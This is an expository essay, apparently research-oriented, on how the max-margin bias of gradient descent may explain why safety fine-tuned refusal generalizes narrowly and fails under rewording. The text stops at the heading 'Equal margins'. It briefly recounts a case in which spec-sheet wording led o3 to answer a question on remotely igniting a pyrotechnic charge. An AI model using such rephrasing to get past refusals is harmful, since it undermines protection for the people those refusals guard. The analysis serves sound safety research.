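# What the max-margin bias of gradient descent predicts about safety fine-tuning

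## Refusal training as a classification problem

Safety fine-tuning is the stage of training in which a language model learns to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. Before this stage, a developer pretrains the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. The pretrained model will continue almost any text, including a request for bomb instructions. Fine-tuning then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, using a far smaller set of conversations. Both stages use gradient descent, which repeatedly calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error on some examples, then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error.

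Refusal learned through this kind of training has three weaknesses. It generalizes narrowly, so a model that refuses requests like the ones in its training data may comply with harmful requests of another kind or in another format. It fails under small shifts, so rewording a request without changing its meaning can turn a refusal into an answer. And later training can erode it even when the later data contain nothing harmful. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) studies this last problem.

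*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) gives an example of a small change in wording that changed the response of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI trained to refuse. o3 fully answered a question, worded like a specification sheet, about the current, battery and wiring for igniting a pyrotechnic charge at a distance. It flatly refused when a request for the same information opened with "Tell me how to light a pyrogen at a distance".

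One possible common cause is a bias in gradient descent that has been proved for much simpler models. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) showed that when many settings of a linear classifier's weights would classify the training examples without error, gradient descent gradually moves towards the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes. A chat model is not a linear classifier, and it produces text rather than labels. To apply the theorem to refusal, we first have to express the choice between refusing and complying as a two-class decision with a score.

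### How a chat model learns to refuse

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers pair each prompt with the response they want and train the model to reproduce that response. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes the usual mixture as ordinary instructions paired with helpful answers and toxic prompts paired with refusals. When refusals make up about 5% of the data, a model will often respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts. The proportion of safety data is similar in Olmo 3, a family of models with a fully public training recipe. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists 2,268,468 prompts in the SFT data of its 7-billion-weight reasoning model, and 89,642 of them, about 4%, come from safety datasets.

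Experiments use far fewer examples. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes on 500: 200 harmful prompts, 200 plainly harmless ones, and 100 harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to kill someone in a video game. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) uses a training set that pairs 80 harmful prompts with eight short refusals in rotation. Because the prompts share so few answers, a refusal in that set looks more like a label than a piece of writing.

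SFT minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target text. Each token of the target response adds to the loss. A token with probability 0.9 adds −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, and one with probability 0.1 adds about 2.3. The loss would reach zero only if every target token had probability 1, which no finite weights can produce.

Preference training uses pairs of answers instead of single targets. In direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), each example has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. The update raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, and DPO measures the change against a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference model. On a harmful prompt, the chosen answer is a refusal. *Index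 SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares human-written refusals with refusals that Index, a small language model, produced under a special instruction, and adopts the model's own. It reports a single pass through over 100,000 pairs, which cover writing and instruction following as well as safety. Pairs can also teach a model not to refuse safe prompts. In the safety data of *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the rejected answer may be a needless refusal. Those pairs train a reward model, a separate network that scores answers during reinforcement learning.

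In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of Hausa, SFT taught the model how to refuse and DPO taught it when to. Adding DPO after SFT cut false refusals to 11% of harmless prompts, while the model still refused every harmful one. But 94–95% of its refusals were now of low linguistic quality, because DPO rewards an answer for being preferred to another, not for being well written.

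Either method can train all the weights (full fine-tuning) or only a small add-on, usually low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues proposed in *LoRA* (2021). LoRA freezes a pretrained weight matrix W and adds a correction BA, the product of two thin matrices. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries, while a correction of rank 16 needs only 131,072. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the pretrained model. For GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, the trainable part could be as small as 0.01% of the total. Chen and colleagues use rank 16 and put the adapters only in a block of middle layers. LoRA restricts how the weights can change but uses the same loss as full fine-tuning.

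### Turning a reply into a score

Take a prompt that asks how to break into a neighbor's house, and suppose (the numbers are invented) that the model refuses with probability 0.9 and complies with probability 0.1. The refusal margin is the log-probability of refusing minus the log-probability of complying:

ln 0.9 − ln 0.1 = ln 9 ≈ 2.2

It is zero at even odds, and swapping the two probabilities gives −2.2. Chen and colleagues define the same quantity for one specific refusal and one specific helpful answer, and use it to track how strongly a model tends to refuse harmless prompts.

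A classifier's margin on an example is the score by which it gets the example right, and is negative if it gets the example wrong. Refusing is right on a harmful prompt, so the margin equals the refusal margin. On a harmless prompt the sign flips, so a model with a refusal margin of −2.2 on a question about baking bread has a margin of +2.2.

If refusing and complying were the only two options, the cross-entropy loss on an example with margin m would be

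ln(1 + e^(−m))

which is the logistic loss of ordinary two-class statistics. At a margin of 2.2 it comes to 0.11. The steepness of this curve sets how hard the example pulls on the weights, and it equals 1/(1 + e^m): 0.1 at a margin of 2.2, and 0.01 at a margin of 4.6, where the probability of refusing has risen to 0.99. The pull shrinks and never stops. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same point about DPO, whose loss can go on raising margins when the labels are nearly separable. Training therefore has work left to do after the model gets every example right, and the drift in the theorem belongs to that late phase.

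DPO fits the two-class form most snugly, because its loss already is this formula. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, write it as a logistic loss on a margin, which for a refusal and a compliant answer comes to

β × (refusal margin now − refusal margin of the reference model)

where β is a constant, 0.1 in the Index training. The subtraction has an odd consequence. Suppose the reference model refuses some harmful prompt with probability 0.1 and training lifts this to 0.4. The odds of refusing have gone from 1/9 to 2/3, a factor of six, so the DPO margin is β ln 6, which is positive, and DPO treats the pair as correctly ordered. Yet the model still complies six times in ten. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) identifies the general problem: where the reference model disfavors the chosen answer, a model can reach a low DPO loss and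 still prefer the rejected one.

There is some evidence that networks represent the two classes internally. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) trained a linear classifier, which takes a weighted sum of a model's internal activations, to predict whether the model would refuse a harmful request. The classifier was right more than 95% of the time on data like its training data, and it also did well on a separate benchmark. This result does not establish whether safety training made refusal predictable in this way by widening a margin.

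### The picture on graph paper

In this example, each prompt is a point on a graph. Its horizontal coordinate measures how harmful the request is, and its vertical coordinate measures how alarming the wording is. The training set contains two harmful prompts, at (2, 1) and (4, 2), and two harmless ones, at (−2, 1) and (−5, −1). The prompt at (−2, 1) is the video-game question, which is harmless but contains an alarming word.

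A linear classifier has one weight per axis. It multiplies each coordinate by its weight, adds the results, and refuses if the sum is positive. The points where the sum is zero form the decision boundary, a straight line through the origin. Data are separable if some setting of the weights classifies them without error. These data are separable because weights (1, 0) make no errors. They give a vertical boundary with both harmful prompts to its right and margins of 2, 4, 2 and 5. Weights (1, 1) give a boundary at 45 degrees, which also makes no errors but passes much closer to the video-game question.

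Doubling the weights doubles every margin without moving the boundary, so we compare boundaries by their normalized margin, which is the smallest margin on the dataset divided by the size of the weights. On this sheet, it equals the distance from the boundary to the nearest point, which is 2 for the vertical line and about 0.7 for the diagonal. (In a deep network, doubling all the weights may multiply the score by four, eight or more, so we divide by the matching power of the weights' size.) No line through the origin has a normalized margin above 2, so the vertical line is the max-margin solution, also called the hard-margin support vector machine.

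The support vectors are the training examples closest to the boundary, here (2, 1) and (−2, 1), and they alone determine the max-margin solution. Removing either of the distant prompts leaves the best line unchanged. Removing the video-game question rotates the line by about 27 degrees and gives weights in the ratio 2 to 1, so alarming wording now counts as evidence for refusing. Harmfulness here is a stable feature, a property that determines the right answer in every setting. Alarming wording is a shortcut feature, which goes with the right answer in training but not elsewhere, and a single example determined whether the classifier used it.

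A language model has far more weights than refusal examples to train on. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) points out that when a linear classifier has more dimensions than training examples, and those examples are separable, infinitely many directions label them all correctly, but only some generalize well. Implicit bias is a training algorithm's tendency to reach some of these solutions rather than others.

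Sasaki and Sato apply this analysis to real language models. They represent each preference pair as a point with one coordinate per model weight. Each coordinate is the rate at which the pair's margin would grow if that weight increased, measured at the start of training. While the weights stay close enough to their starting values for this approximation to hold, DPO amounts to training a linear classifier on those points, and the max-margin theorem applies. Their data include Anthropic's HH-RLHF preference pairs, some of which concern harmlessness. With 100 HH-RLHF pairs and the small model GPT-2, their bound allows at most 14 support pairs. Training on the harmlessness pairs is close to refusal training but not identical, since the less harmful of two answers need not be a refusal.

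They also claim that SFT lacks this structure because its loss involves only the desired answer. That is correct for whole responses but seems too strong in general. At each token, cross-entropy compares the target token with every other token in the vocabulary, which makes it the multiclass version of the logistic loss. When the responses to all harmful prompts are drawn from eight stock refusals, choosing the opening words is close to binary classification, though this last step is an inference rather than a proven result.

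### What two classes leave out

The 0.9 in the break-in example was the total probability of all possible refusals. There are too many to add up, so researchers compare particular texts instead, but longer texts tend to have lower log-probabilities. Suppose a model starts a refusal one time in ten and always finishes it with the same stock sentence. That sentence has a log-probability of −2.3. The model complies the other nine times, but any one compliant answer of 201 tokens, at 0.9 per token, has a log-probability of about −21. Comparing these two texts gives a margin of about +19 in favor of refusing, even though the model usually complies.

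Averaging per token helps, and so does scoring only the opening, but *Safety Offset Learning* notes that a first token such as "I" is not specific to refusals. These scores still detect changes that a count of refusals misses. In that paper, rewriting 658 prompts raised the log-probability of the sentence "I can't fulfill that request" by 16 on average, although a detector found no refusals in the replies to the rewritten prompts.

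It is not obvious whether a partial answer counts as refusal or compliance. For GPT-5, Yuan and colleagues trained three kinds of response: a direct answer, a refusal that points to alternatives, and, between them, high-level guidance without operational detail. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal if it looks helpful but withholds the core of what the user wanted. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) labels safe compliance separately, but notes that the line between it and refusal depends on the judge, and merges the two as "safe" in its remaining measures. A few safe generalities on a dangerous topic could therefore be a refusal under one rubric and compliance under the other, and the model's margin would change with the rubric.

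In a language model, the points come from pretraining and shift during fine-tuning, unlike those on the graph paper, where only the line moves. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) gave identical SFT and DPO to branches of a model that differed only in the last stretch of pretraining, and the branches still ended up different. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) taught three models to refuse by SFT, by SFT on written-out reasoning, and by preference optimization, and found that the method changed how the network computes refusal internally. A prompt's position also depends on the layer. Chen and colleagues show that in Llama-2-7B-Chat, harmful prompts and merely alarming ones are visibly distinct at layer 13 and overlap more and more in deeper layers. Sasaki and Sato's approximation fixes every point at its starting position, and they acknowledge that this is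 not guaranteed to hold throughout the training of a large model.

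## What has been proved about gradient descent and margins

The central result concerns a linear classifier. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, by Daniel Soudry and colleagues, proves that when the training data are separable, the weights after t steps of gradient descent have the form

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

Here log is the natural logarithm, and ŵ is the max-margin solution, scaled so that the closest training examples have a margin of 1. For almost every dataset ρ(t) stays bounded, and in the exceptions it grows no faster than log log t. The first term grows without limit and eventually becomes much larger than ρ(t), so the direction of the weights approaches that of ŵ, even though the loss doesn't penalize large weights or constrain the margin.

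The proof assumes that the loss falls smoothly towards zero as the margin m grows, without ever reaching it, and that the size of its slope shrinks like e^(−m) when m is large. Such a loss has an exponential tail. The logistic loss qualifies because the size of its slope, 1/(1 + e^m), is almost exactly e^(−m) for large m. The proof also assumes a constant step size below a threshold that depends on the data and the loss. A similar theorem covers cross-entropy with more than two classes, where the limit is the smallest set of weights for which the right class outscores every other class by at least 1.

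The classifier has no constant term, so its boundary passes through the origin. Adding a coordinate that equals 1 for every example supplies a constant, but under gradient descent that constant then counts toward the size of the weights. The resulting boundary can differ slightly from that of a textbook support vector machine.

### Why the closest examples take over

Suppose that the loss on each example is exactly e^(−m). Multiply every harmless example by −1, so that a positive score always means a right answer. Each step of gradient descent then adds to the weights

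step size × the sum, over all examples, of e^(−m) × (the example)

Each example pulls the weights towards itself with strength e^(−m), where m is its margin. On separable data these pulls cannot cancel, because each has a positive component along any direction that separates the data. The weights therefore keep growing, and every margin goes to infinity.

As the weights grow, nearly all of the gradient soon comes from the examples closest to the boundary. With weights (1, 0), the four prompts on the graph paper had margins of 2, 4, 2 and 5. The pull from a prompt at margin 2 is e² (about 7.4) times as strong as the pull from one at margin 4. If the weights grow to (5, 0), those margins become 10 and 20, and the ratio rises to e¹⁰ (about 22,000).

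The weights accumulate these steps, so in the limit they point along a sum of support vectors with nonnegative coefficients. This property is the main part of the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for constrained optimization, which any solution of the support vector problem must satisfy. That problem is convex and has a single solution, so a direction that meets the conditions is the max-margin direction.

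The logarithm comes from a short consistency check. If the weights are ŵ log t, a support vector has margin log t and pulls with strength e^(−log t), which is 1/t. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/t grows like log t, as assumed. On the graph paper, ŵ is (0.5, 0) and gives the distant harmful prompt at (4, 2) a margin of 2, so the prompt's pull is 1/t². The sum of 1/t² over all steps stays below 1.65. The total contribution to the weights is therefore bounded for an example that is not a support vector, while that of the support vectors grows without limit. The full proof also has to show that the direction converges. The exceptional datasets are those in which some example sits at the minimum distance from the boundary but has a coefficient of zero in the sum for ŵ.

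### Two points, worked through

Suppose gradient descent trains a linear classifier on two examples, (1, 2) and (1, −1), with labels already multiplied in, using the exponential loss, a step size of 0.1 and initial weights of zero. The max-margin direction is (1, 0), which gives both points a margin of 1. Tilting it upwards brings the second point closer to the boundary, and tilting it downwards brings the first one closer.

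At the start both margins are zero and both points pull with strength 1. The first step takes the weights to 0.1 × (2, 1) = (0.2, 0.1), which is 26.6 degrees away from the max-margin direction. The longer point, (1, 2), has won the opening round. But it now has a margin of 0.4, against 0.1 for (1, −1), so its pull weakens faster. The second weight settles where the upward and downward pulls cancel, at (ln 2)/3 ≈ 0.231. The first weight approaches ln t − 1.67 and never stops growing. The angle that remains, in radians, is therefore about

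0.231 / (ln t − 1.67)

The table uses this formula from step 100 on.

| Steps | Loss | Angle from max-margin direction | Normalized margin (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.58 | 26.6° | 0.447 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.5° | 0.919 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 2.5° | 0.955 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 1.1° | 0.981 |

Between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, the loss falls by a factor of 1,000, but the angle falls by only a little more than half. The angle drops below one degree after about three million steps and below half a degree after about 1.7 trillion.

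The same rates hold in general. The loss falls as 1/t. For almost every dataset, the distance between the current direction and the max-margin direction shrinks only as 1/log t, as does the shortfall in normalized margin. Some papers quote 1/log² t because they measure the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which for a small angle falls short of 1 by about half the angle squared. *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (2026) calls even this rate "notoriously slow" and examines what weaker kind of alignment gradient descent might reach early in training.

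The limit does not depend on the starting point, or on the step size if it is small enough. For the exponential loss, any step size below 1 divided by the initial loss is small enough, and in the example that bound is 0.5. Halving the step size in the example lowers the first weight by ln 2 at late times and changes nothing else. Other starting points on the plane lead to the same late formula if the step size is small enough.

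The starting point can still matter a great deal at any finite time. Each step adds a combination of training examples, so gradient descent cannot change any part of the weights that is perpendicular to all of them. If both points have a third coordinate of zero and the third weight starts at 1, that weight stays at 1 forever. After 1,000 steps the weights are 11 degrees from the max-margin direction instead of 2.5, and coming within one degree takes more than 10²⁶ steps. The theorem still holds, since ln t eventually outgrows any constant. But a language model starts safety fine-tuning with large pretrained weights and has far more weights than training examples. If it behaved like a linear classifier, most of its starting weight vector would be perpendicular to every training example and so would never change.

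Slow convergence can also be useful, because the boundary can keep improving long after the training loss has become small. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* gives the example of a convolutional network trained to classify small photographs. Between epochs 50 and 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003 and the error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the loss on those images rose from 0.52 to 1.18. Stopping training when the held-out loss began to rise would therefore have produced a worse classifier. The theorem does not cover this network, but it predicts the same pattern in the linear case. If a held-out example lies on the wrong side of the max-margin boundary, its margin becomes more negative as the weights grow, and its loss rises like log t.

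### Which losses and algorithms share this limit

Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, asked how much of this depends on the exponential tail. Under some technical conditions, gradient descent reaches the max-margin direction for any loss whose slope eventually falls faster than every power of the margin. It does not reach that direction for losses with polynomial tails. If the slope falls as 1/m², for example, a training example with twice the margin of another always has a quarter of the other's influence on the gradient, however large the weights become, so examples with larger margins continue to affect the direction. Gradient descent also generally fails to reach the max-margin direction with the hinge loss, which is exactly zero beyond a certain margin, because training stops at finite weights that depend on where it began.

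Among the losses Nacson and colleagues studied, those with exponential tails give the fastest convergence to the maximum margin at a fixed step size. Taking larger steps helps much more than the choice of loss does. Because the gradient shrinks during training, they divided each step by the size of the gradient, which improved the rate from 1/log t to log t/√t, where t is the number of steps. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) reports that later analyses improved the rate to 1/t, and to log t/t² with an accelerated method.

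Computing each step from a random sample of the data does not change the limit, and neither does momentum, which carries part of each step into the next. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) lists both results. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* and *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) report that the Adam and Muon optimizers can converge to the largest margin under a different measure of weight size. A fixed penalty on weight size also changes the limit, because the loss then has a minimum at finite weights, which is generally not a max-margin solution.

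### Networks with many layers

In a homogeneous network of order L, multiplying all the weights by a positive number c multiplies the output by c^L. Fully connected networks with ReLU units (which replace negative values with zero) are homogeneous if they have no bias terms, the constants that most networks add at each layer. Their order is the number of layers.

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, follow such a network from the moment when its training loss is low enough to guarantee that it gets every training example right. For the exponential loss, summed over the examples, that means a loss below 1, since a single wrong answer would contribute at least 1. The normalized margin can still dip for short periods after this point. They therefore track a smoothed version,

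log(1/loss) / (size of the weights)^L

The example with the smallest margin contributes most to the loss, so log(1/loss) is close to the smallest margin. With N examples, it is lower by at most log N, which is about 6.9 for a thousand examples. The weights grow without limit, so the difference goes to zero when both quantities are divided by a power of the weights' size.

Lyu and Li prove that the smoothed margin never falls again, and that it rises whenever the direction of the weights changes. They split each small movement of the weights into an outward part, which lengthens them, and a sideways part, which changes their direction. The outward movement alone reduces the loss enough to keep the smoothed margin from falling. The sideways movement reduces the loss further without lengthening the weights, so it raises the smoothed margin.

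They also show that any limiting direction satisfies the KKT conditions for the problem of finding the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. In a linear classifier, only the best solution satisfies those conditions. In a deep network, the conditions guarantee only that no small change to the weights improves the solution to first order, and a far better solution may exist elsewhere. Lyu and Li say that it is easy to construct cases in which gradient descent does not converge to the largest normalized margin. In one setting, *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (2021) proves that the limiting direction is at least a local optimum. Lyu and Li also describe a smooth homogeneous function on which the direction circles forever without converging.

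Real training also departs from the theorem's other assumptions. The result for gradient descent with actual steps requires a smooth network, which rules out ReLU units. The result for ReLU networks applies to gradient flow, an idealization with infinitely small steps. The theorem doesn't cover bias terms, although the margin also rose in the accompanying experiments with biases. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2025) relaxes homogeneity by comparing a network with a homogeneous one that approximates it when the weights are large, and again arrives at KKT conditions. Transformers are harder to fit into this framework. Doubling the weights that control attention concentrates it on fewer tokens instead of multiplying the output by a fixed power of two, and normalization layers cancel changes of scale in the layers before them.

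Growth in the margin was also slow in practice. Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks to recognize handwritten digits, and after 10,000 epochs at a constant step size the normalized margin was about 0.00018. When they increased the step size as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012. By then the loss was below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰, far lower than anyone reaches when training a chat model.

A corollary in Lyu and Li shows that for smooth networks, every limiting direction is the exact max-margin solution for a linear classifier with one coordinate per weight. This classifier is like the one Sasaki and Sato built from preference pairs for DPO, described in the last section. Lyu and Li measure the coordinates at the end of training instead of the start, so the two classifiers match only if training barely changes the coordinates.

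### When labels conflict

All these theorems assume that the model can get every training example right. Safety data may not allow this, since two annotators may disagree about the same borderline request, leaving one copy of the prompt paired with a refusal and another with an answer. *Risk and parameter convergence of logistic regression* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2018) shows what gradient descent does to a linear classifier on any dataset, separable or not.

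They begin by dividing the data. An example goes into the separable part if some direction gets it right without getting any other example wrong (scores of zero on the others are allowed). The examples left over conflict with one another, in the sense that any direction that gets one of them right gets another wrong. Gradient descent then approaches a ray,

v + r u

in which v is finite and r grows like log t. The finite part v minimizes the loss on the conflicting examples. The direction u has the largest margin on the separable examples, out of all directions that leave the scores of the conflicting examples unchanged.

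The two-point example shows this if we switch to the logistic loss and add an ambiguous prompt at (0, 1) that appears three times with a refusal and once with an answer. Only the second weight affects this prompt's score. That weight converges to ln 3 ≈ 1.10, where the classifier refuses the prompt with probability 3/4, matching the labels. The first weight keeps growing like log t, so the direction of the weight vector still converges to (1, 0), and the margins of the two original points still go to infinity.

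A few contradictory labels therefore limit the classifier's confidence on the disputed prompts, while margin maximization continues in the remaining directions. If the conflicts cover every direction, the max-margin theorem no longer applies. For example, with a second disputed prompt at (1, 0), both weights have finite optimal values, so neither diverges. When there are far more weights than examples, as in a linear approximation to a language model, a handful of disputed prompts could not cover every direction.

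The finite part converges much faster than the direction. With step sizes that shrink as 1/√t, Ji and Telgarsky bound the squared error of the finite part by a multiple of (ln t)²/√t, and the squared error of the direction by a multiple of (ln ln t)/(ln t). Gradient descent would therefore learn how often to refuse a disputed prompt long before it found the boundary with the widest margin for the other prompts.

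### Next-token prediction

Conflicts of this kind are common in ordinary text. Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models*, gives the example of a sentence beginning "She is excellent at her role as a", which could continue with "doctor", "lawyer", "reviewer" or "mother". When the same context repeats with different continuations, the cross-entropy loss cannot reach zero. It can approach but not go below the entropy of the data, which measures how unpredictable the next token is given the context.

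Thrampoulidis freezes the part of the model that turns a context into an embedding, a list of d numbers. Only the decoder is trained, which is the final matrix that turns the embedding into a score for each token in the vocabulary. In the training data, some tokens follow a given context and the rest never do. The solution again has two parts. One part is finite and sets the score differences among the tokens that follow a context, so that their relative probabilities match their frequencies. The other part grows without bound, and its direction approaches that of the solution to a support vector problem. That problem asks for the smallest matrix that, for every context, gives equal scores to the tokens that follow it and scores at least 1 lower to all other tokens.

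Thrampoulidis does not discuss refusal, but an example shows what this would mean for it. Suppose that a harmful prompt appears four times in the training set, three times with a refusal that begins with "I" and once with a refusal that begins with "Sorry". The finite part fixes the odds of "I" to "Sorry" at 3 to 1, while the diverging part widens the gap between these two tokens and every other token, including "Sure". Further training would keep raising the refusal margin, at least as measured on the first token, without changing the style of refusal.

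The theorem applies only if the data permit both parts of the solution. One sufficient condition is that d exceeds the number of distinct contexts and their embeddings are linearly independent, meaning that none is a linear combination of the others. The 500 prompts that Chen and colleagues used would meet the first requirement in a model with d = 4,096, but only if the loss counted only the first token of each response, because every later token has its own context. Responses of 100 tokens would bring the total to around 50,000 contexts, and pretraining data contain vastly more. Data can be separable without meeting this condition, so the theorem may still apply to a large training set, but this condition no longer guarantees that it does.

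Frozen embeddings are the bigger departure from practice, because full fine-tuning and LoRA both change the layers that produce the embeddings. Thrampoulidis notes that the two conditions on the data extend naturally to nonlinear models with trainable embeddings, but the convergence theorem covers only the decoder.

### Attention

Attention is the part of a transformer that combines information from different tokens. In a simple version, a matrix W gives every token in the prompt a score based on how it relates to the last token. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the token embeddings. In *Mechanics of Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) train only W in a model with one such layer.

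The training data can be summarized as a ranking of tokens. For all sequences that end in the same token, arrows run from the correct next token to each token in the sequence. If "cat" is the correct next token for a sequence that contains "mat", and "mat" is never correct for one that contains "cat", then "cat" has priority. If the data also contain the reverse case, the arrows form a loop and the two tokens tie. The corresponding support vector problem is to find the smallest W that gives tied tokens equal scores and scores each higher-priority token at least 1 above the tokens it outranks.

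Under gradient descent, the direction of W converges to the solution of this problem, while a finite part of W determines how attention is divided among tied tokens. After long enough training, almost all attention goes to the highest-priority tokens in the prompt. Li and colleagues checked this on random datasets with a six-token vocabulary, using normalized steps. After 4,000 steps, the correlation between W and the predicted direction averaged about 0.987.

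The proof that this happens from any starting point assumes the logarithmic loss and places restrictive conditions on the rest of the model. The output layer must give each token's embedding a score of exactly 1 for its own token and 0 for all the others, which is impossible if the vocabulary is larger than the embedding dimension. In language models, the vocabulary is usually many times larger than the embedding dimension. When Li and colleagues allowed a more general output layer, training often led to a different, locally optimal support vector solution.

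Vasudeva, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Bias and Fast Convergence Rates for Self-attention*, study a closely related one-layer model that assigns a sequence to one of two classes. Earlier work by Tarzanagh and colleagues proved convergence to the max-margin solution only from suitable starting directions. Vasudeva and colleagues remove that restriction when the tokens are nearly perpendicular to one another and all but the best token in each sequence are equally useful. Under these conditions, with normalized steps, the error in direction shrinks as t^(−3/4), far faster than 1/log t. When they also train the output layer together with attention, on data from a specific random model, their bound is the slower 1/log t.

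Other results cover models designed to be easier to analyze. The transformer in *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification* (2025) has no softmax, and its output is linear in the trained weights, so the original theorem applies directly. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) proves a max-margin result for a minimal attention model that learns to find and copy a matching token. That model trains on squared error, which has no exponential tail, but under the paper's assumptions its attention weights still grow like log t along a max-margin direction.

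Li and colleagues also assume that the correct next token already appears in the prompt. This suits copying but usually not refusal, because a request for help with breaking into a house, for example, seldom contains "Sorry" or whichever word opens the refusal. In their model, with the output layer they assume, an example whose target is missing from the prompt has zero gradient, so training on the first word of such a refusal would not change the attention weights.

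## The margin explanation of narrow and brittle refusal

The max-margin theorem identifies the classifier that gradient descent approaches, but that classifier could be a good one. In the graph-paper example, it was the vertical line, which depends only on harmfulness. To explain why refusal generalizes narrowly, we have to show why the widest margin would involve alarming keywords even when harmfulness alone separates the training data. We also have to show why a wide margin would leave prompts so close to the boundary that small shifts make refusal fail.

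### When a shortcut costs less weight

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, address the keyword problem with a small linear model. They had images and online comments in mind, so reading it as a model of refusal is an inference. Each example has a label y, which is +1 (harmful) or −1 (harmless), and these coordinates:

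(B × z, y, noise)

The first coordinate is the shortcut, alarming wording, and the second is the stable feature, harmfulness, which always matches the label. In the shortcut, z is +1 or −1 and matches the label in 90% of the training examples, and B is a number above 1 that makes the shortcut larger in magnitude than the stable feature. The remaining coordinates are independent random numbers unrelated to the label, representing the incidental details of a prompt.

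The max-margin solution has the smallest sum of squared weights that gives every example a margin of at least 1, so we can compare ways of classifying the data by that sum. Using harmfulness alone takes a weight of 1, so the sum is 1. Using alarming wording alone takes a weight of only 1/B, so with B = 10 the sum is 0.01. But it gives a margin of −1 to the exceptions, the k examples whose wording suggests the wrong label, such as the video-game question.

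Noise can make up the difference. In d dimensions, the noise coordinates of an exception form a vector whose squared length is about d, and which is nearly perpendicular to the noise of every other example. Adding 2/d times that vector to the weights (with the sign of the label) raises the exception's margin by about 2 and hardly affects the rest. This costs 4/d. The total for the shortcut and all k exceptions is therefore about

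1/B² + 4k/d

With B = 10, ten exceptions and 10,000 dimensions, that comes to 0.014, about a seventieth of the cost of using harmfulness.

Such a classifier gets every training example right, but only by memorizing the incidental details of the exceptions. A new video-game question has different details, so the shortcut puts it on the wrong side of the boundary.

Theorem 1 in the paper gives conditions under which the shortcut contributes more to the max-margin classifier's score than the stable feature does, with probability at least 1 − 1/(3n). The k exceptions must make up less than a tenth of the n training examples, n must be large enough, d must be at least C₁ k ln(3n), and B must exceed C₂√(d/k), where C₁ and C₂ are constants. The classifier is then right at most half the time on new exceptions. The proof finds a lower bound on the weight norm of any solution that relies at least as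 much on the stable feature as on the shortcut, and shows that a solution combining the shortcut with noise has a smaller norm.

Puli and colleagues also ran a simulation with 300 dimensions, 1,000 training examples and B = 10. The shortcut matched the label in 90% of the training examples but only 10% of the test examples. After 50,000 epochs, training accuracy was 100% and training loss was about 10⁻⁹, but test accuracy was still below 40%, which is worse than guessing. The classifier was right on about 90% of the test examples whose shortcut matched the label and about 30% of the rest. A two-layer network trained on similar data also stayed below 40%. Adding a tiny penalty on weight size to a linear model in 800 dimensions brought test accuracy to about 50%, and heavier penalties lowered it.

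The simulation is far outside the range that the theorem covers, so its result is not strong support for the theorem. With the constants in the proof, C₁ is about 5.6 million, so 1,000 examples with 100 exceptions would need about 4.5 billion dimensions. Loose constants explain only part of this mismatch. With 100 exceptions in 300 dimensions, the formula above gives 0.01 + 1.33 = 1.34 for the shortcut, which is more than the value for harmfulness, and chance overlaps between the noise vectors raise it further. A standard large-sample approximation for Gaussian data suggests that harmfulness would contribute about ten times as much as the shortcut to the true max-margin solution here, which would classify nearly every test example correctly.

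If that calculation is right, something other than the max-margin limit kept the trained model on the shortcut. Training may have been unfinished, which can also leave a model relying on a shortcut. The optimizer may also be responsible, since the runs with a weight penalty used AdamW, a variant of Adam, instead of plain gradient descent.

Safety fine-tuning may meet the theorem's conditions better than the simulation does. Suppose we treat a model with 7 billion weights as a linear classifier with one coordinate per weight, as Sasaki and Sato do for DPO. With 500 prompts, 49 of them exceptions, the theorem requires about 2 billion dimensions. But in 7 billion dimensions, each prompt's noise vector has a length of about 84,000, while the stable feature has size 1. If harmfulness instead had size s, using it to reach a margin of 1 would require a squared weight norm of 1/s². The argument therefore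 depends on harmfulness being weak compared with both the alarming wording and the incidental details of the prompt. A pretrained model might already represent harmfulness strongly, and then relying on the shortcut would reduce the weight norm little or not at all.

### Equal margins

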